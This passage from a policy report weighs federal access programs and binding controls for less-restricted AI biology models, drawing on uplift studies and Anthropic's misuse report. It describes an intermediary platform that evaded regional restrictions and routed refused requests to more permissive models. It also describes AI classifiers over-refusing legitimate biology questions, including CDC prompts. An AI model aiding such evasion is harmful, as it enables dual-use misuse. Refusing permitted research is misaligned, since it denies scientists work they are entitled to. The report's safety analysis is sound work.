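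There is also little evidence that fear of lawsuits holds developers back. They may worry more about the catastrophe itself, or about another government order to switch off their models. Legal protection looks like the weakest of the five options until a developer can name laboratories that it rejects now but would admit if it were legally protected.

### Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab

Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab, which the government announced in October 2026, is the nearest comparison. It combines public money, company credits and access to strong models in one institution. But it is very new, and Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* noted that details of its remit and operations had yet to emerge.

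The government is providing £100 million, or about $134 million. The St Kitts Nevis Observer published the government's account of what the companies have promised:

- OpenAI will provide £100 million in computing and model credits, and trusted access to its most capable relevant models through Rosalind Biodefense.
- Anthropic will provide up to £100 million in model credits, trusted model access and technical support.
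- Google DeepMind will collaborate on research and "look to provide" trusted access to Gemini and its specialized science models.
- Basecamp Research, a British company, will provide access to its AI models for biology.

Companies provide two-thirds of the headline £300 million, largely as credits for their own products. Credits are useful to a lab that would otherwise buy them, but the lab can't use them to pay a virologist's salary, and they cost the companies less than their face value.

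The lab will formally be an independent nonprofit with a scientific advisory committee, and the government also hopes to attract philanthropic money. It will be less independent of its suppliers. *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) quotes praise for the lab from Matt Clifford, who leads Anthropic's international affairs and used to be the Prime Minister's AI adviser. Nothing suggests that he acted improperly. But if the lab ever has to report that a partner's model is unsafe or unhelpful, it will be criticizing a company that supplies its tools.

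The access it has secured is real but vague. OpenAI's share comes through Rosalind Biodefense, which already accepts applicants worldwide, so the lab might have gotten access without a special deal. Anthropic's promise doesn't name Mythos or specify how many people can use its models or for how long. Google DeepMind has promised only to try to provide access. The lab will work with universities and companies, but the government hasn't said whether their scientists can use the less-restricted models.

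Officials and developers could vet an American version of Britain's lab much more easily than a thousand separate laboratories. But it would do little for the laboratories outside it unless it also opened its workspace to visiting teams. Britain's wider biosecurity initiative also funds physical defenses, with another £65 million for biological surveillance and medical countermeasures.

### Objections to a federal program

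Some critics would see a federal access program as a subsidy to a few rich companies. They have a point, since money for Mythos or GPT-Rosalind goes to Anthropic or OpenAI, and scientists who build their work around one model will probably keep buying it. Anthropic also has ambitions in drug research. It has built a laboratory for physical experiments in the San Francisco Bay Area, although a spokesperson told Reuters that the lab is not specifically for drug discovery, according to Business Standard. A university might reasonably hesitate to give its unpublished ideas to a company that could become a competitor.

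The agencies could reduce the subsidy by letting scientists choose among developers and by spending some of the money on open tools. They could also bar developers from using grantees' data in their own drug programs. The government would still have very few sellers to buy from, but a laboratory without federal help buys from the same sellers with less bargaining power.

Dependence on the companies' terms is harder to fix, because OpenAI can change its terms or end access whenever it chooses. A federal contract could require a company to give laboratories notice and time to finish experiments, except in an emergency. But it couldn't guarantee that a model stays online, as the government's June order against Anthropic showed. Laboratories would need records that they can move to another model, and long projects would need a second supplier.

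Slow agencies could ruin the program even if everything else worked, and the missed deadlines on DNA screening and risky research are a bad sign. A rule that automatically approved any application not decided on time would be reckless for High-risk Use, but might be acceptable for Standard Use after a basic identity check. For riskier projects, the government could copy Anthropic's cybersecurity program and let applicants keep a lower tier of access while they wait.

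A federal credential could leave foreign scientists worse off. Rosalind Biodefense is already open to them, and CEPI, one of its early partners, is based in Norway. Congress would face pressure to limit the credential to American institutions, or even to American citizens. In the Ebola outbreak, such a limit could exclude the researchers in Congo and Uganda who are closest to the patients.

The government could accept checks done by close allies, starting with Britain, and assess foreign employees of American laboratories individually. It should also let developers admit foreign teams outside the federal program, subject to export law. Otherwise, the program could reduce access by replacing an international company-run scheme with a smaller American one.

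## The case for binding federal control of access

A federal program that only widens access would leave every developer free to admit anyone it likes. Advocates of binding control want a law that limits this freedom and penalizes developers that lift their biology safeguards for the wrong people. Their options range from a few compulsory checks to a ban on admitting new users.

### People who never agreed to the risk

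When Anthropic lifts its biology blocks for a laboratory, both accept some risk in return for something they want, but the people who would fall ill if someone at the laboratory misused the model have no say in the decision. Governments often regulate agreements that endanger outsiders. For example, a factory usually needs a permit to discharge waste into a river, even if its customers don't object.

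The developer also earns money from each customer it admits, about $14,400 a year from the vaccine laboratory. Suppose admitting the laboratory added a tiny yearly chance of a pandemic costing $13.8 trillion, the estimate for COVID-19. The expected harm to the world would exceed the fee if that chance were above one in a billion. But a company worth $2 trillion can't lose more than $2 trillion, so its expected loss would exceed the fee only if the chance were above about one in 140 million. If the chance were between those two figures, the company would profit from admitting the laboratory even though the expected harm to the world exceeded the fee.

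Nobody can measure odds that small, and the calculation leaves out the value of the laboratory's vaccine to the public. A regulator would have to guess, as the company does, so the argument for a regulator is mostly about who is entitled to guess on other people's behalf. American voters can remove a government that guesses badly, but not Anthropic's board. People in other countries can remove neither, though a pandemic would reach them too.

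Several employees of frontier AI companies also feared that executives would choose profit over safety when releasing models, according to an Axios report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*. Anthropic told Axios that it may hold back releases even at a commercial cost, and it delayed the early training of one recent model to strengthen security, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*. Neither report is about access for biologists. Anthropic may well be sincere, but no law requires it to keep acting this way.

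Even a conscientious company can't control what its competitors do. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release openly. Access programs have the same weakness. A laboratory that Anthropic rejects can apply to OpenAI, so the least careful developer sets the level of risk for everyone. A developer that already vets its users well would lose little from a law that made its competitors do the same.

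### Who wants binding control

Few people calling for binding control are thinking mainly about biologists. Jaano Junction's *'Too Dangerous to Release' Is Becoming AI's New Normal* reprints an April 2026 TIME article that quotes several of them. Representative Mark DeSaulnier, a California Democrat, said only that "I think the federal government has a role to play." That role could be a purely voluntary program, so the statement is not good evidence that he supports licensing. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, went further, saying he didn't know how to avoid government intervention.

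Connor Leahy of ControlAI made the strongest claim. He compared AI safeguards to limits on pollutants in drinking water and conceded that people could argue about how well the government does the job. He thought the government should still set the safeguards because "it's about the separation of powers." The comparison works well for the question of who should decide, but less well in other respects. Access to a biology model may save lives and its risk is very hard to measure, whereas a pollutant does nothing for the person drinking the water and a regulator can measure its concentration.

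Leahy also backed the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown of AI systems that cause certain catastrophic incidents. In a statement published by Rep. Lieu's office, he said that "the government must have the power to shut them down" when AIs threaten national security. But he might not campaign for a law on biology access. ControlAI wants a global ban on superintelligent AI and says it does not support policies that fail to address the risk of human extinction.

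The Los Angeles Times column *What we learned about AI last week should terrify all of us* (2026) argues more generally that AI companies should prove their products are safe before selling them. It compares the companies to an aircraft maker that sells tickets for a six-winged jet before testing whether it can fly. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told the newspaper that AI is a product like any other and that society can choose to regulate it. An aviation regulator can test a jet and then let any airline fly it, but much of the danger of a less-restricted biology model depends on the user, so testing the model alone would settle only part of the safety question.

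A binding law would need support from both parties. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, by 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. Both majorities are well short of the two-thirds needed to override a presidential veto. President Trump explicitly declined to authorize mandatory licensing in his June executive order on AI security.

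### Four designs

No bill discussed here sets rules for which biologists may use a less-restricted model, so the designs below adapt rules from bills about AI models and from existing laboratory regulation. Table entries that name a bill come from that bill, and the others are inferences about how such a law could work.

| | Minimum vetting standards | Approval of high-risk projects | License for each model or access program | Ban until tests are passed |
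|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Developer lifts biology safeguards for any outside user | Project needs help with a listed dangerous topic | New model or major modification (Gottheimer bill) | Developer wants to admit users beyond those it already has |
| Decision-maker | Developer, under federal rules | Health or Agriculture department | National Security Agency (Gottheimer bill) | CAISI or a new agency |
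| Deadline | Each developer publishes its own | 30 days, less in an emergency | 30 days plus a possible 30 more (Gottheimer bill) | None, unless Congress sets an end date |
| Appeal | To the developer, then a federal office | To an independent panel, then a court | To a court | To a court, over whether the agency ran the tests properly |
| Penalty | Fines; loss of the right to admit new users | Fines; loss of access | At least $1 million a day (Hawley–Blumenthal bill) | Fines; possibly criminal charges |

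### Minimum standards for vetting

Under the lightest design, Congress would list what a developer must check before it lifts a safeguard, such as the user's identity, employer, project and biosafety arrangements. The developer would also have to monitor the user and report misuse. OpenAI already imposes many of these duties on its customers by contract, so a law would mainly stop companies from relaxing them to win business.

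Several proposals in Congress take a similar approach to models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists others. Republican Jay Obernolte's FRONTIER Act would require independent audits and incident reports, and would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk".

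Anthropic has privately sent Congress its own draft bill. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), outside evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, which would give Anthropic the court hearing it didn't have in June. The department could ask only over a near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, and no other federal agency could suspend the model.

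That threshold might make sense for switching off a model that millions of people use, but it is much too high for supervising access grants. If a developer forgot to check who worked at a virology laboratory, nobody could show in advance that 50 people would die as a result. A vetting law would need smaller penalties that officials could apply to ordinary carelessness.

Minimum standards only partly address the argument about outsiders. The government would decide how carefully a developer must vet applicants, but the developer would still decide whom to approve and collect the fee.

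### Federal approval of high-risk projects

A stricter law would leave routine access to the developer and require federal approval for a short list of dangerous projects. The vaccine laboratory would submit its growth project to the reviewers, while the rest of the team continued under Standard Use. The list could start from President Trump's 2025 definition of dangerous gain-of-function research.

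A law would extend the reported federal review of High-risk Use to every developer and require the review to follow published criteria. The Health and Agriculture departments could run the review alongside their inspections of pathogen laboratories.

The rules on dangerous pathogens offer a model for appeals and fines. A laboratory that the government refuses to register can appeal to the department that refused it. The 2002 bioterrorism law also sets fines of up to $250,000 for a person and $500,000 for an organization, before adjustments for inflation. Those sums would deter a university more than a large AI company, so fines for AI developers would have to be larger.

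A short list will miss some dangerous work. An attacker could describe a project as harmless, or split it into pieces that each look routine. The developer would still have to monitor approved users, whichever kind of grant they held.

### A license for each model or access program

Licensing would move the decision earlier, before a developer could offer a model to anyone outside the company. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on November 10, 2026, comes close to licensing. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to powerful models before release. The NSA would test, among other things, whether a model could help with biological weapons. A developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before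 releasing the model, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

Congress could define deployment broadly enough to cover access programs. The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), which lapsed, would have set up a review office in the Commerce Department to examine models before deployment. Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues from both parties defined deployment as providing access outside the developer's custody. Giving Mythos to a single vetted laboratory would therefore count as deployment, whereas a law that covered only public releases would not apply to the access programs.

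Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* notes that the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would also make developers hand over code, training data and the model itself on request. The article considers the fine of at least $1 million a day big enough to hurt even the largest companies. That seems doubtful, because a full year of fines at the minimum rate would come to $365 million, less than 0.02% of Anthropic's possible $2 trillion value. The bill would not give the Energy Department formal power to regulate developers, and it includes no new money for the testing, as Chemical Facility Security News' *S 2938 Introduced* (2025) points out.

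Licensing a model would also do little to determine who should use it. The NSA could judge what Mythos can do, but it would not learn whether a particular virologist should have access. To control who gets access, Congress would have to require a license for the access program too, one that covers the program's rules for admitting people.

### A ban until the model passes stated tests

The strictest design would freeze access programs at their current size. Developers could admit more users only after tests had shown, for example, that monitoring reliably catches misuse and that the model adds little to what an attacker could do without it.

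The closest proposals in Congress cover more than biology. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists to protect the public. That condition is easier to meet than a safety test, since Congress can create an agency by law. Crowell & Moring also reports that Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill with criminal penalties for company employees who disable technical safeguards. Unless the bill included an exception, an engineer who disabled a biology safeguard for an approved vaccine developer might be committing a crime.

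A ban that lasts until models pass safety tests requires reliable tests. The Washington Examiner op-ed *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, which supports compulsory safety checks by licensed private firms, argues that the necessary tests "don't exist yet". In biology, as Steph Guerra of RAND has said, nobody can run the decisive test. Testers could use substitutes, such as attempts to break the safeguards or harmless laboratory tasks, but Congress would have to set a passing score in advance, or the ban could become permanent by accident.

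A freeze would also favor whoever got access first. A drug company that enrolled in October would keep using Mythos, while an equally careful university that applied a month later would have to wait.

### The Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose a general system of access control that regulators, not developers, would administer. It has three tiers:

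- AI for Learning covers deliberately limited models for education, which anyone could use anonymously and download.
- AI for Exploration covers more capable models for research and development, with registration and monitoring that get stricter as the models get stronger.
- Full-Scale Frontier AI covers the most capable models. Only vetted organizations could use them, for vetted purposes, and nobody could download them freely.

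Regulators would rate each system for its capability, its autonomy, the possible consequences in its field, and its intended use and safety record. The highest of these ratings would decide the tier:

T = max(T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S)

Here T_C is the tier that the system's capability alone would put it in, and the other three terms are the corresponding tiers for autonomy, field, and use and safety. A system rated 2, 2, 3 and 1 would go into Tier 3. A developer could not offset a dangerous capability by calling its product educational.

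This rule has awkward results in biology. Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 differ mainly in their safeguards. If regulators rated the underlying model, both would probably be placed in Tier 3, and the public would lose access to Fable. If they rated each product with its safeguards on, Fable might qualify for a lower tier. Toh and Jain don't specify which version regulators should test, though an access program would depend almost entirely on that choice.

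Toh and Jain would put systems specialized in biological design in a higher tier than equally capable general models, so even a fairly small one might end up in Tier 3. That tier could include the open tool Evo 2, but people have already downloaded it, and no regulator can take those copies back.

The paper also describes access as a number between 0, for no access, and 1, for anonymous downloads by anyone. This number may not exceed a limit that falls as capability, autonomy and possible consequences increase, and rises with demonstrated safety. The formula expresses the principle but gives only the direction of each effect, so a regulator who admitted ten laboratories and one who admitted ten thousand could both satisfy it.

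Toh and Jain set no numerical thresholds, deadlines, appeals or penalties. They recommend an independent evaluation body to define the tiers, but don't explain how it would vet an organization or a purpose. They acknowledge that limits on frontier access concentrate capability in fewer hands. Their proposal is useful for sorting models, but Congress would have to write nearly all of the access law.

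### Delay and outdated thresholds

The strongest objection to a ban is delay. During an outbreak like the Bundibugyo Ebola emergency of May 2026, a vaccine group without an access grant would have to work with the public model until the tests were finished, however good its biosafety was. Supporters could propose an emergency exception, since regulators can act quickly when they must. In 2020, the Food and Drug Administration authorized Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine three weeks after the company applied. But a new AI office would still be hiring its first biologists and would lack the FDA's decades of experience.

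A license would delay everyone for a shorter time. Anthropic replaced each of its first two Mythos versions in about three months, so a 60-day review could take up two-thirds of the time a version was the newest. Letting the release go ahead if the NSA misses the deadline limits the delay, but it also means a dangerous model could be released before the NSA finishes reviewing it.

Thresholds that quickly become outdated are mostly a problem for licensing. The 2024 bill would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, which would have left out small but capable biology models. Toh and Jain also note that training compute becomes a less reliable guide as algorithms improve. The bill would have required the Commerce Secretary to recommend any changes to the definition at least every two years, but Congress would still have had to act on them. An agency with the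 power to update the threshold could keep up better, though it would also have more room to favor or punish a company.

Minimum standards largely avoid this problem because they apply when a developer decides to lift a safeguard, whatever the model can do. A list of high-risk projects would need regular updates, but biologists could revise it more easily than Congress could revise a law about computing power.

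Another objection to licensing is that approval may make people careless. In a discussion published by Encode, an AI policy group, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute warns that government pre-approval "would create a false sense of security". The reply is to keep monitoring models after release, as Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, suggests. A sensible license would require this, but it would then need much of the same oversight system as minimum standards.

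### Capture and secrecy

Large firms can benefit from regulation that their smaller competitors can't afford. When Sam Altman of OpenAI called for AI licensing in 2023, Americans for Prosperity's *Why Congress shouldn't require licenses to build AI products* described the proposal as his "regulatory moat". The objection applies most strongly to licensing, because a review costs about the same whether the applicant has 40 employees or 4,000. Anthropic's framework would apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or more than $1 billion in yearly AI research spending. This exemption protects start-ups, but it could also leave out a small company with a specialized biology model, which a biosecurity law might need to cover.

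Companies can influence minimum standards too, by helping to write them. Anthropic's draft bill is an early example. Congress might require only what the biggest developers already do, which would make it harder to ask for stricter rules.

Secrecy is already a problem without formal licensing. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the June order against Anthropic turned an unpublished "voluntary" framework into a licensing system in practice. It warns that officials could secretly give one political party early access to a new model and deny it to the other. It proposes compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly letting Congress overrule the decision.

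These remedies work better for decisions about whole models than for decisions about single laboratories. Customers and journalists notice when a famous model disappears, but if officials refuse one virology project, perhaps only the applicant finds out, and the reasons may contain details that nobody should publish. Secrecy is therefore the most serious objection to project approval. Published criteria and written reasons would help too, if officials removed only the dangerous details and published the numbers of approvals and refusals. Congress won't overrule a decision about one experiment, so the applicant would need a court or an independent panel to hear an appeal.

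### Users who go elsewhere

Scientists who can't get a hosted model may switch to an open-weight or foreign one. In the TIME article, the research institute Epoch AI estimated that open models have historically lagged proprietary ones by three to seven months. If that holds, a two-month license review would use up between a quarter and two-thirds of the lead. The objection is strongest against a ban, because one that lasted a year would outlast the lead and from then on mainly restrict people who follow the rules.

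Supporters of control can answer in part that tighter access may also slow some open-model developers, because they train on the outputs of leading proprietary models. Congress could also restrict open releases directly. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill covers them, as did the 2024 bill. But an American fine would be hard to collect from a developer in China with no business in the United States.

When a scientist switches to an open model, the developer also can no longer see the work. Anthropic found its five worrying cases this year because those researchers were using Claude. Under minimum standards and approval of high-risk projects, most biologists could keep using a monitored model, and only a small group would face federal review. Fewer users would therefore leave than under a ban, although those with the most to hide would still have the strongest reason to leave.

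## What wider access adds in risk and in research

Most arguments about access depend on how much a less-restricted model raises the chance of a biological attack and how much it speeds up useful research. Nobody has measured either directly. Researchers have measured uplift, meaning how much better a person performs a task with an AI model than with other available resources, but mostly among beginners. The impressive research results that developers have published are mostly about their own products.

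### Beginners in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory experiment on uplift, which took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group could use the internet but no AI, while the other could also use the best models then available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off.

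The participants had eight weeks to work through five tasks that together modeled how scientists produce a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a type that researchers commonly use in gene therapy and that is not known to cause disease. The participants received no protocol or equipment training, and they had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

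The study mainly measured how many people completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). If one more person in the AI group had finished, the rates would have been almost identical, so the small difference is not meaningful.

The trial can't rule out a large benefit either. Hong and colleagues planned it assuming success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

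AI did seem to help people get further. The AI group did better on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In that group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance. The researchers later pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have made success somewhat less likely or more than twice as likely.

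The models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials, errors that beginners would struggle to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it. Over the weeks, the AI users lost some faith in the models, while the other group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. The models are now more than a year old, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. But the trial left out some of the hardest parts of a real attack, since participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory.

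### The same generation of models on a computer

AI helped beginners much more when they could do the whole task at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems from eight sets of tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to several AI models multiplied their accuracy by roughly three and a half, from about 5% to over 17%. The paper's figure of "4.16× more accurate" is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer with and without AI access.

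Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four tests for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores. On a test of practical virology troubleshooting, novices with AI scored 27.7%, experts 22.2%, and novices without AI 5.1%. The experts could not use AI and had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so this doesn't show that a novice with a chatbot is as good as a virologist. Several models also did better alone than with a novice's help. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2% by itself, while novices who used AI scored 25.3%. Some of the measured uplift may therefore come from people copying answers they could not judge.

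AI did not help novices on a virus-design task, where the group with AI scored 53.4% and the group without it scored 58.2%. The researchers had given every novice the key scientific paper, which Zhang and colleagues suspect removed much of the difficulty. If they are right, a specialist who already knows the literature might also gain less from AI than a novice does. But the researchers had accidentally left out part of the instructions, so the result is weak evidence.

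The study's most alarming figure is the 89.6% of participants with AI who, according to Zhang and colleagues, had little difficulty getting dual-use information. These participants showed no sign of difficulty in what they wrote, but they could include people who never asked for anything a model would refuse. The figure suggests that the safeguards of mid-2025 rarely got in the way, not that 89.6% of participants defeated them.

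The two studies are fairly consistent. Models from mid-2025 greatly improved beginners' answers but had a modest or unclear effect on what beginners could finish in a laboratory. An access program controls advice, so it prevents the most harm when good advice is the main thing an attacker lacks, and beginners usually lack much more than that.

### Why approved scientists are different

A scientist with an access grant probably has what the beginners in Cambridge lacked, including practical skill, experienced colleagues and a working laboratory. Hong and colleagues also suggest that experts can ask a model more precise questions and recognize when its answer is wrong. The model's advice is therefore more likely to determine whether an expert succeeds than whether a beginner does.

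Percentage gains can be misleading, because a model could raise an expert's chance of producing a dangerous pathogen by a much smaller percentage than a beginner's and still add far more risk. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a beginner's chance was one in a million and a model tripled it. The added chance would be two in a million. If the same model raised a trained virologist's chance from 10% to 11%, it would add one in a hundred, which is 5,000 times as much.

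There are far fewer trained virologists than beginners, however, and access programs try to exclude anyone who wants to cause harm. The risk from a program depends on three things:

- how many people it approves
- what share of them would attempt an attack
- how much the model raises an attacker's chance of success

The studies of novices address only the last of these, and they measure it in people who would not normally qualify for a grant.

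### What the developers' own tests show

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could functionally replace the rare experts whose skill is the main obstacle to making a new one. In September 2026, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

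CB-2 is the more relevant threshold for approved scientists, because most of them have much more than a basic technical background. In June, Anthropic called its CB-2 decision on Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, so a model can be dangerous in skilled hands without reaching CB-2. That assessment is the closest thing to a published warning about High-risk Use, the grant that reportedly removes the life-science safeguards.

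The thresholds are too coarse to show how much protection the fallback provides, because Anthropic treats both Opus 5 and the stronger Mythos 5.1 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities.

To test Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had experts try to get dangerous help from it, ran automated tests, and held a tabletop exercise that paired PhD-level biologists with AI experts to see whether the models could match human specialists. The conclusion depends heavily on the judgment of a few people. For example, only three experts gave feedback on the model's help with chemical weapons.

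One of the automated tests, on analysing and designing RNA sequences, may also understate what a determined user could achieve. The model could use a million tokens, which cost about $50 at the public price for Fable 5.1's output. A state program could easily spend a thousand times that, and models often do better on hard problems with more computing time. A test with a larger budget would be better evidence of what well-resourced attackers could do.

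The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that also helped fund the Cambridge trial, warns in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) that combining AI agents with specialized biological tools may create abilities that are not apparent when testers examine each one alone. An approved scientist is quite likely to combine them, for example by having Mythos plan a project and run Evo 2.

Developers have often acted on the possibility of danger before they had firm evidence of it, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT agent in 2025. That was sensible because the possible harm was so large. But a precautionary rating does not measure risk, so critics are right to ask for better evidence before it justifies years of restrictions.

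### The scientists Anthropic cut off

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 10, 2026) contains some of the best available evidence about what happens outside tests. It covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* describes the report's five biology cases, which involved chikungunya virus, bird flu, orthopoxviruses (the family that includes smallpox) and two projects on toxins.

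In the chikungunya case, someone asked Claude in May to help write a grant application for research that would make the virus more transmissible and better at evading the immune system. A classifier blocked the request. The application described the researchers as civilians, but Anthropic linked the work to a military research institute. The user had reached Claude through an intermediary platform that got around Anthropic's regional restrictions and passed rejected requests to other companies' more permissive models. Anthropic banned the accounts and worked with partners to take down the network, but the operator later returned under new identities.

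In the longer bird flu case, a researcher outside the United States exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on how the virus adapts to mammals and spreads through the air. According to Anthropic, its classifiers kept the researcher away from its more capable models. The weaker models helped mainly with data analysis and study design, and the company estimated that they provided only limited uplift. Anthropic was judging its own safeguards, but a company trying to exaggerate the danger might have chosen a higher estimate.

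CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that the people involved were working scientists. Anthropic did not claim to have caught anyone building a weapon, and it could not "assert that they intended harm". Research on how bird flu adapts can help health agencies recognize a dangerous strain early.

Andrew Weber, a former senior Pentagon official who reviewed the report before publication, went further in The New York Times, calling the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models. But the published evidence shows only that state-linked scientists did research that could support a weapons program and hid some of it from Anthropic.

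Others doubted the whole account. The National (2026) quoted an X user who complained that Anthropic "says more stuff that cannot be verified" and that the media repeats it without asking questions. An anonymous post is a weak rebuttal, but outsiders can't check the cases. Anthropic withheld the scientists' names, institutions and countries, partly because it was unsure about their aims. Besides Weber, the microbiologist Susan Monarez, who briefly led the CDC in 2025, reviewed the report in advance and found it credible. Letting an independent body examine the underlying conversations confidentially would answer the complaint much better than these advance reviews.

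Another figure helps put the five cases in proportion. The Western Journal's *Anthropic Says It Stopped Foreign 'Bad Actors' from Using Claude AI* quotes Anthropic as saying that it examined 30 days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, even though Anthropic had special reason to suspect these users.

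None of the biology cases involved Fable or Mythos, so they provide little evidence about whether vetted scientists would misuse a less-restricted model. They do show why a developer might want vetting, and Weber himself wants to limit such models to trusted researchers. But the chikungunya application also suggests that vetting has limits, because a reviewer who believed the paperwork would have thought the team was civilian.

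### What the blocks cost

Anthropic specified that the 85% cut in biology fallbacks from August 2026 applies only to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) described this as 85% fewer interventions on "medical or biology questions", which could easily lead a working biologist to expect the same cut for advanced questions.

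The percentage alone also isn't enough to work out how many harmless questions, such as one from a patient about a blood test, the classifier still blocks. Out of 1,000 such questions, an 85% cut would leave 135 blocked if the classifier had originally blocked 900, but 30 if it had originally blocked 200.

The bigger problem for scientists is that Anthropic's definition of a false positive excludes legitimate dual-use research, which the company blocks on purpose. When the vaccine laboratory asks Fable how to grow its virus and gets sent to Opus, the classifier is working as intended. The laboratory would still be blocked if Anthropic eliminated every false positive. A fair measure of the harm to science would also count legitimate questions like this one.

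Many people have complained, but few of them are biologists describing a particular project that went wrong. The commentator thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the range of blocked biology questions "(sometimes comically) broad". Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of such interventions. Those users are not necessarily biologists. The refused CDC prompts are better evidence of harm to public health because they came up in court, but it was an earlier model that refused them, and Anthropic resolved the problem.

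These accounts show that the blocks annoy people and cost Anthropic some business, but not how many months of research scientists have lost to them. Developers could find out by asking blocked users what they did next, since a scientist who rephrased the question and carried on lost far less than one who abandoned a vaccine design.

### How much the models help research

The evidence on research gains is more detailed, but most of it comes from Anthropic. The company published the first three results in the table in September and announced the last one when it launched Mythos 5 in June.

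| Reported gain | Who measured it | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly 50% of Mythos 5.1's protein designs bound to their targets, against a typical 10–15% | Two outside organizations tested the designs | The typical rate comes from the field in general, not from a control group |
| On three targets, the proteins bound ten times as strongly as the best designs from past competitions | Two outside organizations tested the designs | For one target, the comparison left out a rival design that binds elsewhere on the protein and is about as strong |
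| Seven open-source biology models ran 1.4 to 2.5 times as fast | Anthropic | The savings in computing costs are estimates |
| A model trained by Mythos 5 outperformed one published in *Science*, at a hundredth of the size | Anthropic | The company had not yet published the results |

The protein result is the most convincing, because outside organizations did the experiments. To get ten working designs, a laboratory would have to test about 20 at a 50% success rate, compared with 67 to 100 at 10–15%. The higher rate could save a small laboratory a lot of money. The later steps in making a drug, such as clinical trials, still take years however good the design is.

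An access program should be credited only with the benefits of AI to biology that scientists could not get without a grant. Anthropic's scores for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 suggest that these added benefits are very small outside the blocked subjects.

The independent studies of novices are evidence about benefits as well as risks. If AI helps a beginner learn to grow cells six days sooner, it can do the same for an honest student. The Cambridge trial can be cited to show that the risk is small, but it also failed to show a large benefit for beginners. Trained scientists probably gain more from AI because they are better at using its advice, whether their aims are honest or malicious.

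At little extra cost, a federal program could produce much better evidence of what access adds for real laboratories. If it had more qualified applicants than places, it could choose among them by lottery and, a year later, compare those who got access with those who didn't. The comparison would include laboratories whose projects failed, which company announcements tend to leave out.

### What a gate on hosted models still prevents

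Controls on a hosted model reduce risk only to the extent that an attacker can't get similar help elsewhere. The chikungunya case shows how easily a user can switch models, since the intermediary platform automatically sent rejected requests to models with weaker safeguards. An open-weight model on the attacker's own computer would be even harder to control.

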